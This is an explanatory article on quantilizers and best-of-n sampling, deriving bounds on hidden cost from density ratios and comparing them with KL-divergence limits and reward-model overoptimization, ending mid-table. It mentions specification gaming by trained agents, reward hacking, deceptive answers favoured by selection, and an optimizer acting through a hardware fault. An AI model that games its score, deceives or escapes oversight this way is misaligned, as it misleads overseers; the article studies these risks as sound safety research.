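# Best-of-n sampling as an approximate quantilizer, and what repeated draws do to its guarantee

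## Quantilizers and the bound on hidden cost

A quantilizer is a decision rule that ranks actions by a score, keeps a top fraction of them, such as the top one per cent, and returns one of those at random. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed it in 2015 for systems whose score leaves out part of what their operators care about. She proved that choosing from the top one per cent raises the expected amount of unscored harm at most a hundredfold compared with choosing at random from all the actions, whatever that harm may be. Developers seldom build exact quantilizers, but they often use best-of-n sampling, which generates n candidate answers, scores them all and keeps the top one. The two procedures are similar enough that part of Taylor's guarantee applies to best-of-n, but how much of it remains when a system selects repeatedly needs to be worked out.

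### Why maximizing a flawed score is risky

Engineers can rarely write down everything they want from a machine, so they give it a computable stand-in, called a proxy score. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects failures of this approach. A program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners ran up points by circling over a single boost instead of finishing the race. Simulated creatures evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over. Other simulated bodies, trained to swim, gained free energy from errors in the physics engine.

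A score can match people's wishes on nearly everything a person would do and still badly overrate a few unusual actions. Maximization tends to select those actions because the error puts them at the top of the ranking.

Taylor's abstract, which MIRI reprinted when it announced her paper (MIRI's *New paper*), gives the example of a system told to win money on the stock market that has no regard for whether it causes a crash. With invented numbers, suppose human traders choose among 1,000 plans, each with probability 0.1 per cent, and the programmers rank the plans by expected profit. The most profitable plan also crashes the market, which costs everyone else 1,000,000 in the same units as profit. The other 999 plans do no unscored harm. Averaged over the human traders' choices, the harm left out of the score is only 1,000 per decision, which might pass for a tolerable error. A maximizer chooses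 the crash every time, so its average is 1,000,000.

### Base distribution, hidden cost and density ratio

The *base distribution* p is the distribution that candidates are drawn from before selection. Its users trust it to produce harmful actions only rarely. Taylor suggested weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. In the trading example, p gives each plan a probability of 0.001. The *hidden cost* c(a) of an action a is a non-negative harm that the proxy score does not measure. In the example, it is 1,000,000 for the crash plan and zero for the rest, so it averages 1,000 under p. A candidate's *score quantile* is the share of the base distribution that scores below it. The crash plan has score quantile 0.999, and the plan ranked tenth from the top has 0.990.

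Selection changes how likely each output is. Write Q for the distribution after selection. The *density ratio* Q(a)/p(a) is then the number of times likelier an output has become. If some rule returns the crash plan one time in ten, its density ratio is 0.1/0.001 = 100. Two summaries of the density ratio recur throughout the subject. *Max-divergence* is the natural logarithm of the largest density ratio over all outputs. *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average of the logarithm, taken over the selected outputs and measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms:

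KL = Σ Q(a) · ln( Q(a)/p(a) )

The difference between a maximum and an average matters a good deal here, as a few rules applied to the 1,000 trading plans show.

| Rule | Largest density ratio | Max-divergence | KL divergence | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from the base distribution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Random plan from the top 10% | 10 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 10,000 |
| Random plan from the top 1% | 100 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 100,000 |
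| Always the top plan | 1,000 | 6.91 | 6.91 | 1,000,000 |
| Base draw 99% of the time, top plan 1% | 10.99 | 2.40 | 0.016 | 10,990 |

The rule in the bottom row has a small KL divergence from the human traders, but it makes the crash eleven times as likely and raises the expected hidden cost by the same factor. Because KL divergence is an average, it can be small even when the probability ratio is large for one rare output, and that output may cause all the harm.

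Taylor had used the maximum in an earlier forum post, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, about a nanofactory meant to print burritos that resemble human-made ones. She measured a distribution's "bits of unnaturalness", which is max-divergence computed with a base-two logarithm, so each additional bit doubles the limit on expected cost. One reader replied that the maximum seemed harder to hack than KL divergence.

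### The q-quantilizer and its bound

For a fraction q between 0 and 1, a *q-quantilizer* ranks the actions from highest proxy score to lowest and makes a cut where their cumulative base probability reaches q. Each action a above the cut gets probability p(a)/q, where p(a) is its base probability, and each action below the cut gets zero. An action that straddles the cut gets the remaining probability. For example, if q is 1 per cent and the actions above the cut have a total base probability of 0.8 per cent, they share 80 per cent of the selection probability. The straddling action gets the other 20 per cent, even if its own base probability is 0.5 per cent. When q = 1, the result is the base distribution, which amounts to pure imitation. As q shrinks towards zero, the rule approaches a maximizer over the actions the base distribution contains.

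The construction never gives an action more than p(a)/q. Since hidden cost is never negative, the bound follows in one line:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) · E_p[c]

Here E_Q is the average after selection and E_p is the average under the base distribution. The expected hidden cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. The trading example reaches both limits exactly because its one harmful plan is at the top of the ranking, so no smaller factor could hold in general. The proof doesn't depend on what the hidden cost is or which plans carry it. This is its main advantage, since a designer who could name the harm would put it into the score.

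Taylor used the same reasoning against an old objection to unambitious agents, which is that an agent content with a "good enough" result might build a maximizer and hand it the job, since maximizing is a very effective way of doing well enough. MIRI explained that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. For example, if people would hand the decision to a maximizer one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most one time in 10,000.

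### In what sense quantilizing is optimal

Many rules satisfy the bound, including imitation. Taylor's second result is that no rule that satisfies the 1/q bound *for every possible hidden cost* achieves a higher expected proxy score than the q-quantilizer.

Suppose a rule Q gives some action a* a probability greater than p(a*)/q. Let the hidden cost be 1 for a* and 0 for every other action. The expected cost is then p(a*) under the base distribution and Q(a*) under the rule. Since Q(a*) exceeds p(a*)/q, the rule breaks the bound for this cost. Any rule that keeps the bound for all costs must therefore cap the probability of every action a at p(a)/q. Under these caps, moving probability from lower-scoring actions to higher-scoring ones raises the expected proxy score, and continuing until no such move is possible produces the q-quantilizer.

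The result depends on the condition "for every possible hidden cost", which describes a designer who knows nothing about where the harm lies and plans for the worst arrangement of it. A designer who knew that a crash was the only danger could rule out the one plan that leads to it and maximize over the other 999, getting a better score with no hidden cost.

The cap also rules out some natural alternatives, such as rewarding a system for a high score, penalizing it for unlikely actions, and letting it take the single action with the best total. Carey pointed out that where actions form a continuum, any single action has base probability zero, so a rule that settles on one has an infinite density ratio and no limit on its hidden cost. The penalty does not help, because the quantilizer's protection comes from choosing at random.

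The best choice of q depends on how much stricter selection raises the expected proxy score. If the expected hidden cost under the base distribution is at most k, and score and cost are in the same units, the guaranteed value of a q-quantilizer is its expected proxy score minus k/q. Moving from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 raises the subtracted term from 10k to 100k, so it improves the guarantee only if it adds more than 90k to the expected score. If scores vary little across the base distribution, imitation (q = 1) gives the best guarantee.

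### When errors in the score can have either sign

The one-line proof works only if hidden cost is never negative, meaning that the proxy score may overrate an action by any amount but never underrate one. Carey, whose paper restates and extends Taylor's theorems, examined what happens when hidden cost can be negative. He split an action's true value into the proxy score plus an unknown remainder, negative for hidden harm and positive for hidden benefit, and assumed only that the remainder averages at least −k over human demonstrations.

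If hidden benefits are possible but never exceed b, the q-quantilizer is still the best rule, but its guarantee is weaker. Its true value is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q minus b(1−q)/q. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do hidden good worth 1,000,000 and the other half do hidden harm of the same size. The remainder averages zero, so k = 0 and the base distribution looks harmless. If the proxy score happens to favour the harmful half, a 0.5-quantilizer loses 1,000,000 on average, which is the largest loss the formula allows. Taylor's original bound still holds, since the expected harm has only doubled, from 500,000 to 1,000,000, but selection has removed the benefit that offset it. Taylor raised this problem in the burrito post, noting that ordinary acts may change the course of history for better or worse, and that one bit of selection is enough to remove every act whose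 distant effects are good.

Carey's conclusions are less favourable to quantilizers for other kinds of error. Suppose hidden harm has a ceiling but hidden benefit does not, as for a trader who can lose no more than a fixed stake. Then either maximizing the score, which risks at most the ceiling, or imitating the base distribution gives the best guarantee, and no intermediate q improves on it. If neither harm nor benefit has a ceiling, only imitation gives any guarantee. Any other rule chooses at least one action more often than the base distribution does and at least one less often. An adversary can assign enormous harm to the first action and a compensating benefit to the second, which leaves the average under the base distribution unchanged but lowers the rule's expected value without limit.

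How much this weakens the case for quantilizers depends on the task. The one-sided assumption is reasonable for a narrow task, where the score already counts the good an action does and mostly omits the damage it could do. The assumption is hard to defend for a system that acts widely in the world over a long period.

### A safe base distribution and a single choice

A q-quantilizer can multiply the base distribution's risk of catastrophe by up to 1/q, so the bound is useful only when that risk is small. If a draw from the base distribution causes a catastrophe one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most one time in 10,000. If the base rate is one in fifty, the bound is 2, which places no limit on a probability. MIRI conceded that the approach "depends strongly on how we specify the action distribution", and a model of human behaviour learned from data may give dangerous outputs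 more probability than people would. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as a theoretical tool more than a practical design.

The factor 1/q also applies only to a single decision. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where harm can depend on how several choices combine.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) replaces the limit on average harm with a limit on how many states have a corrupt reward. Its agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold, goes there and stays. If one state in a hundred has a corrupt reward, the paper's analysis puts the best threshold at 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. The agent's average shortfall against the best achievable reward approaches zero as the share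 of corrupt states shrinks. Here too, the safety comes from choosing at random among many options that look good, so the agent is unlikely to pick one of the few with a corrupt reward.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty scores. In Mountain Car, the score rewarded a car for being far to the right, though the aim was to reach the goal quickly. In Hopper, it rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, though the aim was to stay up and travel. In Video Pinball, it was the in-game score, and there was a hidden penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. He trained neural networks to imitate the best-scoring fraction of recorded human play and compared them with plain imitators and with reinforcement learners that maximized the faulty score.

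The maximizers gamed the score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them on true performance. Quantilizers beat plain imitation only in Hopper, where a 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better, and they did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The theorem applied only to Video Pinball, the one task where the errors ran in a single direction. Even there, the theorem assumes an exact quantilizer, and Carey's networks only approximated one, using a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations and five training runs per setting. The results support quantilizing over maximizing, but they provide little evidence on whether a quantilizer is worth using when imitation is available.

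### Best-of-n sampling as a procedure

An exact quantilizer needs to know the score at which the top fraction q begins. That cut-off is unknown for a language model because nobody can list all its possible outputs. Best-of-n sampling doesn't need the cut-off. It draws n candidates independently from the base distribution, computes the proxy score of each and returns the highest-scoring one. Every candidate counts as one *raw draw*, whether or not it is returned, so a best-of-100 selection uses 100 raw draws. The score needed for selection varies from batch to batch, so the density ratio is no longer a quantilizer's constant 1/q.

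## One selection: best-of-100 compared with an exact one-per-cent quantilizer

Best-of-n returns a candidate below a given score quantile only when all n candidates fall below it. If no two outputs share a score and each output has a tiny base probability, a single draw falls below score quantile u with probability u. The draws are independent, so all n of them fall below u with probability u^n. Differentiating with respect to u gives the density of the returned candidate's score quantile:

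n · u^(n−1)

A plain draw from the base distribution has density 1 at every quantile, so this expression is also the density ratio. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from the same density and point out that it depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged.

Best-of-100 has a density ratio of 100 at the very top of the ranking, 37 at score quantile 0.99, 0.62 at 0.95 and 0.003 at 0.90. The ratio passes 1 at about 0.955, so selection makes candidates above that point more likely and candidates below it less likely. A 0.01-quantilizer has a constant density ratio of 100 above 0.99 and zero below.

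### Why no output becomes more than n times likelier

Language models produce discrete outputs, and several outputs can tie on score, so the smooth formula is an idealization. The limit of n holds without it. Best-of-n can return an output a only if a is among the n candidates. Each candidate is a with probability p(a), so the chance that at least one of them is a equals 1 − (1 − p(a))^n, and this is never more than n·p(a). A tie-breaking rule settles which of the tied candidates to return, but it cannot return one that was not drawn. Putting n in place of 1/q in Taylor's one-line proof then gives

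E_Q[c] ≤ n · E_p[c]

for every non-negative hidden cost c. The argument makes no use of the score. It holds for any method of choosing one of n base draws, including a method designed to do as much harm as possible.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact probability that best-of-n returns a particular output, when all outputs have distinct scores, as F^n − G^n. Here F is the probability that a single base draw scores no higher than that output, and G is the probability that it scores strictly lower. In the example of the 1,000 trading plans, the crash plan has F = 1 and G = 0.999, so best-of-100 returns it with probability 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5 per cent. The expected hidden cost is about 95,200, compared with 100,000 for the exact 0.01-quantilizer.

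### The two rules side by side

| | Best-of-100 | Exact 0.01-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score quantile | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Median score quantile | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Chance of landing in the top 1% | 63% | 100% |
| Chance of landing in the top 5% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Largest density ratio | 100 | 100 |
| Max-divergence (nats) | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 3.6 | 4.6 |

The mean score quantile of best-of-n is n/(n+1). This is also its *win rate*, the chance that the returned candidate outranks a fresh draw from the base distribution. Best-of-100 returns a candidate from the top one per cent with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. In the other 37 per cent of cases, none of the hundred candidates is in the top one per cent.

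The quantilizer's advantage in rank also holds for other values of n. Best-of-n lands in the top fraction s with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n, which is at most ns because (1 − s)^n is at least 1 − ns by Bernoulli's inequality. The 1/n-quantilizer lands there with probability ns, or with certainty once ns reaches 1. The quantilizer is therefore at least as likely as best-of-n to land in any given top fraction, and its expected proxy score is at least as high.

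This agrees with Taylor's optimality theorem, since best-of-n is one of the rules that keep every density ratio at or below n. Switching from the exact rule to best-of-100 lowers the average rank by about half a percentile and leaves the worst-case factor unchanged.

### Where harmful outputs sit in the ranking

Suppose a set of harmful outputs has base probability p. If harm is independent of the score, each rule returns a harmful output with probability p, so selection adds no risk. In the worst case, all the harmful outputs rank at the top. Best-of-n then returns one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, and the 1/n-quantilizer returns one with probability min(1, np).

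| Base probability of harm | Worst case, best-of-100 | Worst case, 0.01-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 50% |
| 1% | 63% | 100% |
| 2% | 87% | 100% |

The two columns are almost the same when harm is rare, which is when either guarantee is useful. Best-of-100 does noticeably better only when harm is so common that neither rule would be acceptable.

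Best-of-100 can also be the more dangerous of the two rules, depending on where the harmful outputs fall. Suppose they occupy the score quantiles from 0.98 to 0.99, just below the quantilizer's cut. The 0.01-quantilizer never returns them, while best-of-100 returns one with probability 0.99^100 − 0.98^100, or about 23 per cent. An operator who knew this would have reason to prefer the quantilizer, but one who doesn't know where the harmful outputs fall has only the worst-case factor to go on, which is the same for both rules.

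Tests run before a system is used can also miss the worst case. If the top 0.1 per cent of the ranking turns from entirely good to entirely bad, average quality under the base distribution falls by 0.1 per cent of its possible range, too little for most tests to detect, while average quality under best-of-100 falls by 9.5 per cent of the range. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove more generally that if two quality profiles differ only in the top fraction δ of the ranking, their averages under best-of-n differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n of the full range. They conclude that a fault in the top δ is practically undetectable until n is around 1/δ.

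An audit of best-of-100 therefore has to focus on the high-scoring outputs it tends to return. Ten thousand base draws contain only about a hundred from the top one per cent, so averaging over all of them mostly measures outputs that the deployed system will almost never return.

### Drawing more candidates without selecting harder

In best-of-n, n sets both the number of raw draws and the limit on the density ratio, so raising n to get a better candidate also loosens the guarantee. To separate the two, a sampler can draw N = mn candidates, rank them by proxy score, and return one of the top m at random. With m = 10 and n = 100, it draws 1,000 candidates and picks one of the best ten at random.

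The density takes three steps. Any one of the N candidates has density 1 at score quantile u. It is among the top m if at most m − 1 of the other N − 1 candidates score higher, and each of them does so with probability 1 − u. If it is among the top m, the rule returns it with probability 1/m. Multiplying these together and adding over the N candidates gives

(N/m) · P(Binomial(N−1, 1−u) ≤ m−1) = n · P(Binomial(N−1, 1−u) ≤ m−1)

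where Binomial(N−1, 1−u) stands for the number of the other candidates that score higher. A probability is never more than 1, so the density ratio is never more than n, however many candidates the operator draws. With m = 1 the expression reduces to n·u^(n−1), the density of best-of-n. As m grows, the law of large numbers turns it into a step from 0 to n at score quantile 1 − 1/n, which is the exact quantilizer.

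| Rule, with the density ratio at most 100 | Raw draws | Mean score quantile | Chance of landing in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 (m = 1) | 100 | 0.9901 | 63% |
| Random one of the top 10 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.9945 | 88% |
| Random one of the top 100 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.99495 | 96% |
| Exact 0.01-quantilizer | – | 0.9950 | 100% |

The chance of missing the top one per cent falls as about 0.4/√m, so halving it takes four times as many draws. The final column also gives the worst-case probability of selecting from a harmful set whose base probability is one per cent. This probability rises towards the quantilizer's 100 per cent as the approximation improves.

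Ten times the computation raises the average rank by less than half a percentile, so few operators would adopt the rule just to imitate a quantilizer more closely. The rule is more useful to someone who already has 1,000 draws. Picking the single best candidate allows a density ratio of up to 1,000, while picking at random from the top ten limits it to 100.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, derived the same rule in a different way. They maximized the expected proxy score minus a penalty for density ratios above a chosen limit M. The penalty uses the *E_M-divergence*, the average over base draws of the amount by which the density ratio exceeds M, counted as zero where it does not. When the weight on the penalty equals the highest possible score, the best rule is the base distribution restricted to its top 1/M by proxy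 score, which is the 1/M-quantilizer.

They propose approximating the quantilizer by drawing N candidates and choosing at random among the top N/M, rounded up. If N is no larger than M, this is ordinary best-of-N. Once N exceeds M, more draws make the approximation more accurate without changing the limit M.

### What the KL formula measures

The KL figure for best-of-n comes from averaging the logarithm of the density ratio, ln n + (n − 1)·ln u, over the returned candidates. The average of ln u is −1/n, so

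KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 100, the KL divergence for best-of-n is 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62 nats. The quantilizer's density ratio is the same for everything it returns, so its KL divergence and max-divergence are both ln 100, or about 4.61 nats.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the best-of-n formula, which many papers on language models treated as the exact KL divergence, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. The true KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats, because neither output's probability can more than double. The formula gives 3.62 nats at n = 100 and grows without limit as n increases.

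The discrepancy arises because the same output can appear more than once among the candidates. If no output has a base probability above δ, the formula overstates the true value by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 100 and no output likelier than one in a million, that is under 0.02 nats. The formula is accurate for long free-form answers but can be badly off for yes-or-no questions. It never understates the change, so it is a safe upper bound.

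Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the upper bound from KL divergence to all f-divergences, which measure the difference between two distributions by averaging a convex function of the density ratio. He also used Rényi divergence, a family of measures in which higher orders give more weight to large density ratios. KL divergence has order 1, and max-divergence is the limit as the order goes to infinity. For best-of-100, the smooth density gives a Rényi divergence of 3.62 nats at order 1, 3.92 at order 2 and 4.61 in the limit.

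Many developers train models to score well while penalizing KL divergence from the original model. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the rule with the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. This rule multiplies the base probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(c·u), where u is the output's score quantile and the constant c sets the strength of selection. At the same KL divergence, best-of-n has a win rate less than one percentage point lower. The gap is largest at n = 2 and shrinks as n grows.

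This is compatible with Taylor's result that the quantilizer is optimal, because the two results limit different quantities. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence as best-of-100 keeps the top 2.7 per cent. At that divergence best-of-100 scores higher, with a mean score quantile of 0.990 against 0.987 for the quantilizer, but its largest density ratio is 100, against 37. At equal max-divergence, the quantilizer scores higher. An operator worried about average drift from the original model should therefore prefer best-of-n, while one worried about an unknown and rare catastrophe should prefer the quantilizer.

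The BoNBoN result assumes that the score used for ranking also decides which answer wins. Sriraman and Block instead decide the winner by true quality, which can differ from the score. Their bound on the win rate that best-of-n loses against any chosen competitor includes a term proportional, up to a logarithmic factor, to n times the share of ordinary pairs that the proxy score puts in the wrong order. The n-fold factor that applied to harm here applies to ranking mistakes. They also show that, in the worst case, no method that only draws and scores candidates improves on best-of-n with a well-chosen n by more than a logarithmic factor. If n is badly chosen, true quality can still fall as the score rises.

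### A limit on KL divergence does not limit harm

Take a catastrophic event with a base probability of 10^-20. Consider a rule that draws from the base distribution 99 per cent of the time and triggers the event the remaining one per cent of the time. Its KL divergence is

0.01 · ln(0.01/10^-20) + 0.99 · ln 0.99 ≈ 0.414 − 0.010 = 0.404 nats

The formula for best-of-3 gives ln 3 − 2/3, or 0.432 nats. So any KL limit loose enough to allow best-of-3 also allows a rule that makes the catastrophe 10^18 times more likely. Best-of-3 can raise the catastrophe's probability to at most 3 × 10^-20.

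Under a limit on KL divergence, making the base distribution safer barely helps. With a limit of 0.432 nats, an event with a base rate of 10^-20 can have a probability of up to about 1.1 per cent. Lowering the base rate to 10^-40 reduces that maximum only to about 0.5 per cent, because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the density ratio. A limit on the density ratio itself would reduce the maximum by a factor of 10^20.

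A flawed proxy score can produce a rule that triggers a catastrophe one time in a hundred, even if nobody intends it. When a developer maximizes the proxy score minus β times the KL divergence, the best rule gives each output a probability proportional to its base probability times e^(score/β), a standard result that Beirami and colleagues restate. An output with base probability 10^-20 then reaches one per cent if the proxy score overrates it by about 41.5β relative to everything else. If the score has no upper limit, nothing in the method prevents an error of that size. Best-of-n is immune to this failure because it uses only the order of the scores. An error of any size can only rank the output first, and the output must still appear among the n draws.

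KL divergence can also fail to reflect more ordinary changes. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch observed that rules with the same KL divergence can behave in radically different ways. In their experiments, response length varied widely with no matching change in estimated KL divergence.

The E_M-divergence does register the catastrophe. With M = 100, the rule that triggers the event one time in a hundred has an E_M-divergence of 0.01, all of it from that one event. If hidden cost never exceeds some ceiling C, splitting each output's probability into the part below M times its base probability and the part above gives

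E_Q[c] ≤ M · E_p[c] + C · E_M

A limit on E_M-divergence is therefore a workable way to relax the quantilizer's cap, but only if the excess it permits is no larger than the probability of catastrophe the operator would accept. An E_M-divergence of one in a thousand allows a one-in-a-thousand chance of the worst outcome.

### Softer ways of choosing among the candidates

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) draws n candidates and, instead of always taking the top one, picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(score/λ). The *temperature* λ sets how closely the choice follows the scores. A temperature near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very high one ignores the scores and returns a base draw. For a fixed λ, the result approaches the rule that weights each base probability by e^(score/λ) as n grows. With scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the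 two is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. For 100 candidates, the bound is 0.014 nats at λ = 0.5, which guarantees a close approximation, and about 55 nats at λ = 0.1, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

Soft best-of-n returns one of n base draws, so the density ratio never exceeds n. If the scores have a fixed range, a tighter limit applies. Let A stand for e^(1/λ). With scores between 0 and 1, each candidate has a weight between 1 and A, so even the highest-scoring output faces n − 1 rivals with a weight of at least 1 each. Its density ratio is at most

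n · A / (A + n − 1)

At λ = 0.5 and n = 100, the limit on the density ratio is 6.9, and adding candidates cannot raise it above 7.4. Selection is weak, however. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean score quantile is only about 0.65. The largest density ratio is then about 2.3, well below the limit, and a quantilizer with that same ratio has a mean score quantile of 0.78. Soft selection suits an operator who wants to trade score smoothly against KL divergence, but a quantilizer selects higher scores under the same limit on the density ratio.

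*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) varies the number of draws instead. Its Best-of-Poisson rule picks a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. Assuming evenly spread scores, the rule's KL divergence was at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the optimal KL-penalized rule with the same expected proxy score.

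The density of Best-of-Poisson is (μu + 1)·e^(μ(u−1)), which peaks at μ + 1 at the top of the ranking. This peak equals the expected number of raw draws, and the counting argument explains why. The expected number of copies of an output a among the candidates is p(a) times the expected number of draws, and the rule cannot return an output more often than it draws it. An occasional batch of several hundred candidates therefore does not weaken the average guarantee, as long as the number of draws does not depend on the candidates.

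### Does selection buy too little for its cost?

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post on building quantilizers from models trained on human text, objects that selection is inefficient. It measures the benefit in bits of optimization, where each bit halves the fraction of outputs that the selection rule keeps. Drawing n candidates takes n times the computation but gives only log2(n) bits, so 100 draws give 6.6 bits and 1,000 give 10. The post concludes that developers would probably do better to use the computation for larger models and longer training, and that any gain in power brings a matching loss of safety.

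The arithmetic is right, but the number of bits is a poor guide to how much selection helps. Selection is useful when the base distribution already produces good answers at a reasonable rate. If one draw in a hundred solves a programming task and the score reliably recognizes solutions, best-of-100 raises the success rate from one per cent to 63 per cent. If one draw in a billion solves it, the same 6.6 bits raise the success rate only to about one in ten million, and the objection is decisive.

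The guarantee also comes from the small number of bits. Max-divergence in bits is log2(n), so the same number measures both the optimization and the permitted increase in the probability of harm. A method that gained forty bits by selection alone could make rare harm about a trillion times more likely.

One commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that do not start from a trusted distribution, not to make a trusted distribution even safer. The commenter also suggested avoiding the extra computation by training a second model on the selected outputs. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch did something close to this, training a model on the best and worst of eight candidates so that a single draw imitates best-of-8. But an imitation has no automatic limit on its density ratio, because the counting argument does not apply when the model writes a new answer instead of choosing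 from n existing ones.

A more serious worry in the post is that harder selection could favour deceptive answers. A model asked to write as a good and capable scientist may sometimes write as a deceptive machine pretending to be one. If that happens in one draw in 10,000, best-of-100 returns such an answer up to one per cent of the time. The commenter also considered an unsafe base distribution a larger problem than the statistical drawback of filtering.

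### Is a quantilizer only an optimizer with a short output?

Another objection holds that a quantilizer adds nothing to the older idea of a powerful optimizer that may output only a few bits. Suppose random strategies behave like random computer programs, so that a strategy describable in b bits turns up about once in 2^b draws. A quantilizer that keeps a fraction slightly smaller than 2^-b will then do at least as well as the best b-bit strategy, because strategies at least that good already fill the top of the ranking.

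The converse also holds. A list of pseudo-random draws from the base distribution that is a few times 2^b entries long will almost certainly include one from the top 2^-b fraction. Giving that entry's position takes only a few more than b bits, so an optimizer with that much output can match the quantilizer's performance. By this argument, quantilizing does not make an optimizer safe if limiting its output does not.

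The equivalence applies to performance on the stated goal but not to harm, which depends on what the bits can select. A six-bit message to an arbitrary machine can trigger any action the machine's builder has assigned to that message. In best-of-100, the optimizer's 6.6 bits pick one item from a list of a hundred draws from the base distribution. If those draws come from a good model of ordinary human behaviour, the optimizer can choose the most effective human-like plan on the list, but it cannot write its own. Even an optimizer that selects for harm can pick a harmful item only if the list contains one, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability that a single draw is harmful.

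The comparison with a short-output optimizer is therefore accurate for best-of-n. It effectively restates the guarantee when the base distribution is trusted, but it isn't reassuring when the base distribution is random programs, because nobody has reason to think the effective ones are harmless.

The bound covers the output that the rule returns and assumes that scoring the candidates has no other effects. A plain random draw above a cut-off and a superintelligent optimizer limited to 6.6 bits may have the same limit on harm from their returned outputs. But the optimizer might also act through another channel, such as by exploiting a fault in the hardware it runs on, and a limit on the density ratio of the returned output does not cover that.

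## Best-of-n against a learned reward model

In practice, the proxy score in best-of-n sampling usually comes from a *reward model*, a neural network that gives each answer to a prompt a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers, each marked with the one people preferred. Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest score, whether that score reflects quality or an error in the model. As n grows, the *true reward*, meaning how good the returned answer really is, often rises at first and then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing. Researchers call this fall *overoptimization* or *reward hacking*. It can happen even when the n-fold bound on expected hidden cost holds.

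### A gold model in place of human judges

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect on language models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then ran best-of-n with each proxy and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

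They plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution. With the base distribution's average reward set to zero, the curve that fitted best was

R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

The constant α measures how fast selection helps at the start, and β measures how fast the gain wears off. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, reaching zero again takes far more draws than reaching the peak. If the curve peaked at n = 31, for instance, it would return to zero at about n = 52,000.

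Gao and his co-authors chose this curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested it by running best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and it still fit. Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. β fell as the proxy grew, so with larger reward models the gold reward peaked after more selection. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers with a 6-billion-parameter one reduced the benefit of selection, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

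The design misses any error that the gold model and its proxies share. If both overrate some kind of answer, the experiment counts that answer as good. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that reward models may resemble each other more than they resemble people. They also warned against extrapolating from their systems, which could not deliberately manipulate the score, to systems that can.

### One worthless answer in a thousand

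An invented example shows how true reward can fall while the bound holds. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is worthless but outscores everything else, perhaps because the reward model is overly impressed by some rare format. Every other candidate is worth exactly its score quantile, so the ranking is perfect up to 0.999. Using the best-of-n density, the expected value of the returned answer is

∫₀^0.999 u · n·u^(n−1) du = n/(n+1) · 0.999^(n+1)

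The first factor is the mean score quantile, which rises towards 1 as n grows. The second is almost exactly the chance that a batch contains no worthless candidate, and it falls towards zero. For the exact 1/n-quantilizer, the expected value is very close to 1 − 1/(2n) − n/1,000 for n up to 1,000.

| n | Chance that best-of-n returns the worthless answer | Expected value, best-of-n | Expected value, exact 1/n-quantilizer |
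|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 26% | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 | 0.00 |

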